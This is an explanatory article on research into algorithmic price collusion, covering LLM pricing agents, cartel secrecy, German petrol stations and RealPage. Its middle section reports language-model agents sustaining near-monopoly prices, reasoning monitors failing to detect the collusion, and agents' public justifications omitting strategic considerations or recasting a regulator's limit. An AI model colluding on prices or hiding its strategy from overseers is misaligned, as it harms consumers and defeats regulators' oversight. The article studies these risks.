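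The next table shows these profits when both modes are equally likely. The last column gives what a seller would earn by charging the low price despite advice to charge the high one.

| Output fidelity | Chance that the rival also gets high-price advice | Profit after high-price advice | Profit after low-price advice | Profit from ignoring high-price advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 58% | 2.37 | 2.63 | 2.87 |
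| 0.9 | 82% | 2.73 | 2.27 | 3.23 |

At a fidelity of 0.9, high-price advice appears profitable because a seller that receives it usually has a rival that received it too. Retraining therefore makes the model recommend the high price more often. But the advice doesn't cause the rival's high price, and a seller that ignored it would earn more. This is what Calvano and colleagues call spurious collusion.

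The model in this example always ends up recommending the low price if its fidelity is below the critical value of 0.789. At higher fidelities, it can settle on either low prices or mostly high ones, depending on its initial propensity. At a fidelity of 0.85, it ends up recommending the high price about 74 per cent of the time, provided the propensity starts above about 0.15 and retraining uses enough data to average out chance. The occasional low prices make the coordination harder for an outsider to recognise.

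When the provider retrains the model on little data, chance can push it towards competition. Cao and Hu simulated 20 runs for each batch size, with the modes equally likely at the start. Runs ended in high prices 15 per cent of the time when the provider retrained after every round, 70 per cent when it retrained every four rounds, 95 per cent for every 16 rounds and 100 per cent for every 64. They argue that the long gaps between major model releases therefore increase the risk of collusion.

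The sellers in Cao and Hu's model do not monitor each other, but the provider needs data on both sellers' prices and profits. Cao and Hu point out that providers collect user data by default, but this does not show that a provider retrains its AI model to give more profitable pricing advice. Their model also leaves out any pricing history that sellers might include in their prompts. The June 2026 revision, *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture*, concludes that using different providers, adding noise to the advice or following it less closely all push the market towards competition.

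Jo, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing*, also find in a theoretical model that consumers are worse off when algorithms are more closely correlated. But prices can be high even when the models differ. When Keppo and colleagues paired models of different sizes, the larger one apparently set a high price and the smaller one followed.

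Similarity can be a handicap when agents need to do different things. *The Symmetry Trap* proves that in symmetric games where players would do better by taking different roles, learning agents that start out identical converge on an equilibrium in which both randomise in the same way. Collusive schemes in which firms take turns as monopolist also require different roles, so a shared model may help sellers raise prices together more than it helps them divide a market.

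### What the reasoning reveals

A language model's stated reasoning seems to let outsiders see its policy. *Faithful yet Collusive* examined whether this reasoning helps identify collusive pricing, using nine models in two-seller markets and eight of them in three-seller markets. Each run lasted 300 rounds, and all sellers in a market used the same model.

With three sellers, the study recorded which rivals' prices each agent mentioned in its reasoning. It then tested statistically which sellers' past prices helped predict the others' prices. The agreement score is the number of links found by both methods divided by the number found by either. The table gives averages over six runs per model, with profits measured by the profit gain Δ.

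| Model | Δ | Agreement between reasoning and behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.55 | 0.44 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −0.59 | 0.40 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −0.68 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −1.57 | 0.33 |

The correlation between the two measures was only 0.25 and not statistically significant (p = 0.083). An overseer who looked for sellers whose reasoning did not match their behaviour would have missed GPT-5, which had the best match and the second-highest profits.

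However, a low score does not prove that the reasoning was false. In a typical run, Sonnet 4.5 reached nearly the monopoly price within 20 rounds and stayed there. Prices that barely move contain little information about who responds to whom, just as a market without deviations provides little evidence about punishment. GPT-5's prices fell in a price war and then recovered, so the statistical test had much more price movement to analyze.

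The content of the reasoning was more informative for some models. In the two-seller markets, the study classified each agent's words and prices as competitive, cooperative or neutral and measured how much the two distributions differed, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). Haiku 4.5 scored 0.03 and Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.10. When these models expressed cooperative intentions, they generally priced cooperatively, so a reader of their reasoning could have identified the coordination. But none of the open models used cooperative language, including Mistral 7B, whose profits with three sellers were slightly above the competitive level. The results therefore support the study's conclusion that reading the reasoning is not enough on its own, but they don't support the stronger claim in its subtitle that such monitoring "cannot detect collusion".

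Riemer, Tosato and colleagues provide more direct evidence in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, because they changed the agents' pricing themselves. They adjusted a reasoning model's internal activations by varying amounts, which strongly affected prices and profits. Seven language models then read the agents' reasoning and looked for collusion, but their judgements were essentially unrelated to the adjustments (correlation 0.025, p = 0.867).

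This shows that pricing can change without the text changing in a way these judges could recognise. Riemer and colleagues rule out interpreting the algorithms as a way to regulate them, and propose instead that agents must pass a behavioural test before making market decisions. Yet their own adjustment worked by changing the model's internal activations, so measuring those activations might reveal something that the text does not.

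Fish and colleagues' test with rewritten plans showed that an agent's stated reasoning can influence its price without fully explaining how the agent set that price.

### Intervening while agents set prices

Overseers can also act on prices directly. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez used a repeated duopoly to compare three interventions: passive logging, a single request to revise a price, and a veto. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-Chat V3 and GPT-5.4 mini.

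The veto brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices to the competitive benchmark, while the revision request pushed DeepSeek-Chat V3's beyond it. GPT-5.4 mini's prices stayed above the competitive level under every intervention. The estimated effects on the study's index of high pricing were −0.89 for the veto and −0.46 for the revision request, but the ranking of the interventions reversed between models. A regulator could not assume that a method effective on one model would work on another.

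Instructions to the agents have also had inconsistent effects. Telling agents to avoid collusion brought prices down almost to cost in Keppo and colleagues' experiments, but in Riemer and colleagues' experiments it either made little difference or raised prices further, sometimes almost to the monopoly level.

Anto and Vazquez also compared each agent's private notes, its public justification for its price, and a structured form in which it disclosed its own conduct. In some cases, the public justification left out strategic considerations that appeared in the notes. In others, the notes did not make the strategy clear either. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, described the regulator's limit in its notes as something it had discovered about the market. The structured disclosure was the clearest of the three, but none of them reliably revealed how an agent had interpreted the rule.

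## Whether withholding market data weakens collusion

Competition authorities have long held that detailed market data helps firms collude. The 2010 US merger guidelines, for example, treated coordination as more likely where firms can promptly and confidently observe their rivals' competitive moves. The argument for restricting such data is that firms must detect deviations to sustain collusion and need data about rivals to detect them, so firms with less data will collude less.

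Withholding market data may not always weaken collusion. Arslan and colleagues' learning agents kept prices high with fixed partners even when they could not see their rivals' prices, and limiting data would not affect sellers that never relied on detecting deviations. Firms may also be able to use their own sales or the market price to detect deviations, without any shared data. Even if they need shared data, they may not need much. Two firms that set their outputs weekly could deter deviations with an exact record of about one week in 440, or with a complete record that arrived six years late.

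Even when both premises hold, withholding market data may not weaken collusion, because the data that expose a deviation can also help a firm plan a more profitable one.

### Better public signals

The theoretical case for restricting data comes from Kandori's *The Use of Information in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (1992). Kandori calls one signal more informative than another if adding noise to the first can reproduce the second. He proves that a more informative signal enlarges the set of payoffs that players can sustain in equilibrium without randomising their actions.

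In the duopoly, a public signal with a detection rate of 0.5 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05 allows an average profit of 11,094. If the false-alarm rate falls to 0.01, the best average profit rises to 11,221. The firms can still sustain any outcome they could sustain before, because they could recreate the old signal by using a public lottery to overlook 4 per cent of the bad signals and treat 4 per cent of the good ones as bad.

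This reasoning requires the firms to ignore part of what they know. They can do this jointly when they all see the same signal and the same lottery, but nobody can make a firm ignore information it holds privately. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018), in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, show that the result can then reverse, and cartel members can collude more easily when they know less about one another.

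### Cartels that kept secrets from their members

In the 1990s, European producers of isostatic graphite held cartel meetings in Italy at which they passed around a calculator. Each firm secretly added its own sales, so every firm learned the total and could work out its own market share, but not the others'. Members of a cartel in copper plumbing tubes originally exchanged figures for each producer, but from 1998 a statistical bureau sent them only totals. Both cartels were already plainly illegal, so a wish to comply with antitrust law does not easily explain why they hid individual firms' figures.

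According to Sugaya and Wolitzky, more data can help a cartel detect deviations and adjust its prices to market conditions, but it also helps a member choose when to deviate and at what price. The help to deviators matters most when firms divide a market into home territories, because a firm can then easily notice a rival selling in its territory and set its own price without knowing about demand elsewhere.

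In a constructed example, sellers A and B each have a home region and agree to stay out of the other's. Each region has one buyer per period, and the most that buyer will pay alternates between 10 and 6. Each seller knows the timing at home but not whether the other region is currently at 10 or 6. Supplying the home buyer costs nothing, and supplying the other region costs 2. If either seller enters the other's region, they compete in both from then on, and neither can charge more than 2 at home.

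If A can see B's past prices, it knows when B will charge 10. It can then enter at just under 10 and gain almost 8. Without that data, A can charge just under 6 and be sure of the sale, or just under 10 and win it half the time. Either way, it gains only about 4 on average.

A is most tempted to deviate when its own next period will be poor, because it then loses only 4 in the first period of competition, 8 in the second, and so on. The sellers need a discount factor δ of at least 0.59 to stay out of each other's territory when B's past prices are visible, but only 0.43 when those prices are hidden.

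The advantage depends on B noticing every attempt to enter. If B notices only when it loses the sale, A can offer just under 10 and, if that fails, try again without consequence. The required δ then goes back up to 0.59, so secrecy no longer helps. Sugaya and Wolitzky find the same pattern in a model where one number governs both how well firms detect entry and how well they know demand in their rival's region. Collusion is easiest at an intermediate level of transparency, so a rule that removes some of the data could help a cartel that had too much.

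Secrecy does not help firms collude in every market. Sugaya and Wolitzky report that in another paper they found perfect monitoring to be best for collusion when firms choose outputs and demand is linear, as in the duopoly in earlier sections. They also construct an example in which secrecy helps although demand and costs never change, but their proof covers only discount factors between 0.148 and 0.149. They chose to keep the proof simple, and say that a more complicated equilibrium could widen this range. Secrecy also helps when demand in one market is 100 times that in the other and one firm's discount factor is 0.142 while the other's is 0.949.

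The evidence from actual cartels is suggestive at best. Of the four European cartels that relied heavily on sales totals, three also divided the market into home territories or allocated customers, compared with ten of the other 20 in the same survey. The difference is not statistically significant, and Sugaya and Wolitzky call the classifications highly subjective. They also acknowledge the simpler explanation that firms may report their sales more willingly if rivals will not see the figures. They accept that the conventional view has worked well elsewhere, citing a 1997 study of Danish ready-mixed concrete.

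*The Value of Privacy in Cartels*, by Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, gives a more direct example: a bidding cartel that kept the planned winning bid secret from the designated losers when it feared defection. A designated loser that wanted to win the contract had to guess how low to bid, and could break with the cartel and still lose.

These cases weaken an argument that firms use in court. Wolitzky told MIT News that firms accused of collusion point out in their defense how little information they shared. Awaya and Krishna (2020), in *Information exchange in cartels*, note that authorities regard exchanging individual firms' prices or sales as anticompetitive, whereas exchanging aggregate figures, perhaps through a third party, is legal. The graphite and copper-tube cartels chose to exchange aggregate figures.

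### Data about demand

Information about demand differs from information about rivals' actions, and its effect depends on when firms receive it. If firms learn the state of demand after setting their outputs, they can tell whether a low price came from a rival's extra output or from weak demand. In the duopoly with noisy demand, publishing the demand figure after each period would make monitoring effectively perfect. The firms could then sustain 11,250 each at any δ above 0.529, and weak demand would not cause price wars.

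Firms that learn about demand before setting their prices can choose when to deviate. In Rotemberg and Saloner's theory, they are most tempted to do so during a boom. Suppose two sellers offer the same product and have no production costs. Buyers want 6 − p units in a slump and 10 − p in a boom, where p is the lower of the two prices, and the two states are equally likely in every period. The monopoly price is 3 in a slump and 5 in a boom.

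If the sellers charge those prices, each earns 4.5 in a slump and 12.5 in a boom, or 8.5 on average. A seller that slightly undercuts its rival in a boom also takes the rival's 12.5, but competition then reduces its later profits to zero. The sellers can charge 5 in a boom only if 12.5 ≤ 8.5 × δ/(1 − δ), so δ must be at least 0.595. Less patient sellers have to lower the boom price to make undercutting less attractive.

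If the agents don't know the state of demand, they do best to charge 4 in every period. Each then expects to earn 8 per period, deviating would gain it an extra 8 once, and a δ of 0.5 is enough to sustain collusion. The next table compares the outcomes. Buyers' surplus is the total amount by which buyers value their purchases above the price.

| δ | What the sellers know | Slump price | Boom price | Average profit each | Average buyers' surplus |
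|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | Demand | 3 | 1.71 | 5.79 | 19.5 |
| 0.55 | Nothing | 4 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| 0.55 | What an intermediary discloses | 3 or 4.49 | 4.49 | 8.24 | 9.3 |
| 0.7 | Demand | 3 | 5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 0.7 | Nothing | 4 | 4 | 8 | 10 |

Withholding demand data from the impatient sellers raises their profits and nearly halves buyers' surplus. Withholding it from the patient sellers lowers their profits and raises buyers' surplus, because they can already sustain the monopoly price in a boom and must now set prices without knowing demand.

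The intermediary's row follows the method of *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026), which considers a shared pricing algorithm that observes demand and selects what to tell the sellers. In this example, the algorithm announces about two-thirds of slumps and otherwise stays silent. After an announcement, the sellers can charge the best slump price. Silence means there is probably a boom, but the remaining doubt makes undercutting just unattractive enough that the sellers can charge 4.49.

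Sugaya and Wolitzky prove in general that the policy that is best for sellers reveals low demand to them and conceals high demand. When the monopoly price rises with demand, prices under this policy are at least as high at every level of demand as they would be if sellers knew demand. In earlier models, including one of their own from 2018, better demand forecasts could help or harm consumers, but those models assumed that sellers saw the full forecast. Sugaya and Wolitzky report that Martin and Rasch (2022) found similarly mixed effects when sellers monitor one another imperfectly.

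### Learning programs that know demand

Ye (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, tested how demand data affects Q-learning programs in the market just described. The programs chose among 11 prices from 0 to 5. They always saw their rival's last price, so the experiment varied their information about demand but not about deviations. Each condition had 1,000 simulated sessions.

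| Which programs saw demand | Profit each, δ = 0.96 | Profit each, δ = 0.76 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 6.89 | 3.37 |
| Neither | 7.04 | 3.66 |
| One | 6.65 | 1.92 |

Ye concludes that demand data lowered profits and benefited consumers, because programs that could see a boom had a stronger incentive to undercut. At δ = 0.76, the most common outcome was a lower price in booms than in slumps, as Rotemberg and Saloner's theory predicts for impatient sellers. But rational sellers at either discount factor would be patient enough to charge the monopoly price in both states, and demand data would raise their profits from 8 to 8.5, so the theory does not explain why the programs earned less.

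Part of the reason may be the size of the programs' tables. Letting a program see demand doubles the number of situations it has to learn about, from 121 to 242, and Calvano and colleagues' programs also did better with a smaller table when demand was fixed. The comparison is also selective, because the profits for programs with equal information come only from sessions that ended in the most common pricing pattern. At δ = 0.96, for example, that pattern accounted for 48 per cent of sessions when both programs saw demand and 74 per cent when neither did, so the small differences in profit may not hold across all sessions.

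Giving demand data to only one program had a much larger effect at δ = 0.76. The informed program lowered its price in booms, and the uninformed program could not tell this from a deviation. The uninformed program set low prices to avoid being undercut, and both earned little. This suggests that shared data may support high prices by helping programs interpret each other's moves, even if the data make undercutting more tempting.

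### Petrol stations in Germany

Germany publishes petrol prices through a Market Transparency Unit for Fuels, so stations can see one another's prices and pricing software can learn from them. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, summarise their study with Assad and Xu of what happened after self-learning pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017.

The researchers could not observe which stations bought the software, so they looked for abrupt changes in the number of price changes per day, the speed of response to rivals, the response to crude oil prices, and the response to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed within four weeks of each other. About 20 per cent of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

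Stations that adopt software may differ from other stations in ways that also affect their margins. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, reasoning that head offices often help pay for new technology. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15 per cent, and that the effect was much stronger at stations with local competitors than at those without. In markets with two or three stations, margins were almost 40 per cent higher where all had adopted than where none had.

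In markets where every station had adopted algorithmic pricing, stations became more likely to respond immediately to a rival's price cut, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This fits a strategy of deterring price cuts, but it also fits Brown and MacKay's model, in which fast sellers choose their most profitable response to rivals' prices and prices rise without punishment.

The study is good evidence that pricing software softened competition, but it does not isolate the effect of monitoring. Prices were public both before and after stations adopted the software, so adoption changed how stations used the data. Margins might have risen less if the software had lacked access to rivals' prices, but the study has no group of stations for which those prices were hidden. The estimated effect could also reflect another change within a brand that happened at the same time as adoption.

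### RealPage and rules on non-public data

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024, the US Justice Department and eight states sued the company, alleging that it combined competing landlords' confidential data to reduce competition. Sugaya and Wolitzky report that RealPage collects rents and occupancy rates from its clients and makes over 50,000 phone calls a month to gather more. According to one estimate, it has more than 95 per cent of the market for pricing software in large apartment buildings, although its clients account for only about 10 per cent of all American rentals.

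RealPage collects data from landlords but, citing antitrust risk, does not give them detailed data about particular competitors, even when they ask. Sugaya and Wolitzky suggest that the secrecy may also discourage landlords from undercutting the recommended rents, but they admit they have no direct evidence that this was its purpose. There is better evidence that RealPage tried to make landlords follow its recommendations. Managers could accept recommendations in bulk but had to reject them one at a time, and built-in limits could block price reductions that the model had calculated.

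According to Sugaya and Wolitzky, a settlement proposed in 2025 would bar RealPage from using competitors' prices from the previous 12 months, or its non-public surveys, to calculate recommended rents. It would also ban features that push landlords towards accepting recommendations or favour increases over reductions.

The 12-month limit would do little by itself to prevent punishment between patient rivals. In the duopoly with a weekly δ of 0.998, a complete record that arrived a year late would still easily deter deviations. The limit is more likely to matter by making the recommendations less accurate. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's model, a less accurate algorithm lowers collusive profits. Consumers benefit if the algorithm was forecasting the level of demand and the demand curve is a straight line, but they lose if it was forecasting a cost that all the sellers share. The ban on features that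 encourage acceptance makes deviating easier whatever data the algorithm uses.

The evidence on rents is mixed. In a study by Calder-Wang and Kim that Sugaya and Wolitzky discuss, landlords that adopted the software charged much less than others during the financial crisis and modestly more in other years. Their pricing fitted a model of joint profit maximisation better than one in which each landlord maximised its own profit. But the study compares landlords with and without the software, so, like the German study, it does not show what would happen if the software lost its confidential data.

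A 2023–24 US Senate bill went further than the proposed settlement. As Ye quotes it, the bill would have banned any pricing algorithm that "uses, incorporates, or was trained with nonpublic competitor data". It would still have allowed algorithms to learn from posted prices, such as those at German petrol stations. Ye also cites Harrington (2025), who argues that the real problem with shared pricing software is its objective, and that restricting data will not solve it. A supplier that designs its software to maximise its clients' joint profit can pursue that goal with public data too.

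The European proposals that Clark and Ershov describe focus on liability rather than data. In 2018, Germany's Monopolies Commission, an advisory body, suggested two possible changes if evidence emerged that algorithms were making markets more collusive. Firms accused of an infringement might have to prove that their algorithms had not contributed to it, and EU competition law might cover the outside experts who supply the algorithms. A British expert panel said in 2019 that the law might have to change if there were further evidence of algorithms coordinating tacitly.

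### What buyers lose

Buyers also use price data, and a seller gains little by cutting its price if few buyers notice. Consider two petrol stations with 100 customers each, where every customer will pay up to 10 above cost. If all the customers compare prices, a station that slightly undercuts a collusive margin of 10 gains 1,000 by taking its rival's customers. Competition would reduce both stations' profits from 1,000 to zero, so they need a δ of at least 0.5 to collude.

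Suppose a rule now hides the prices from public websites, and only 20 of each station's customers still compare them. Undercutting then gains a station just 200. But competition is also much milder, because a station can always earn 800 by charging its 80 loyal customers the full margin. In the one-shot equilibrium, the stations vary their prices at random and each earns 800 on average. A breakdown of collusion therefore also costs each station 200, and the required δ is still 0.5.

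If the stations can still read each other's signs, the rule does nothing to prevent collusion. Even if it ended collusion, their combined profit would fall only from 2,000 to 1,600, whereas ending collusion with prices still public would reduce it to zero. A rule that restricts only non-public data, such as the occupancy rates RealPage collects, avoids this problem because tenants do not use those data to choose an apartment.
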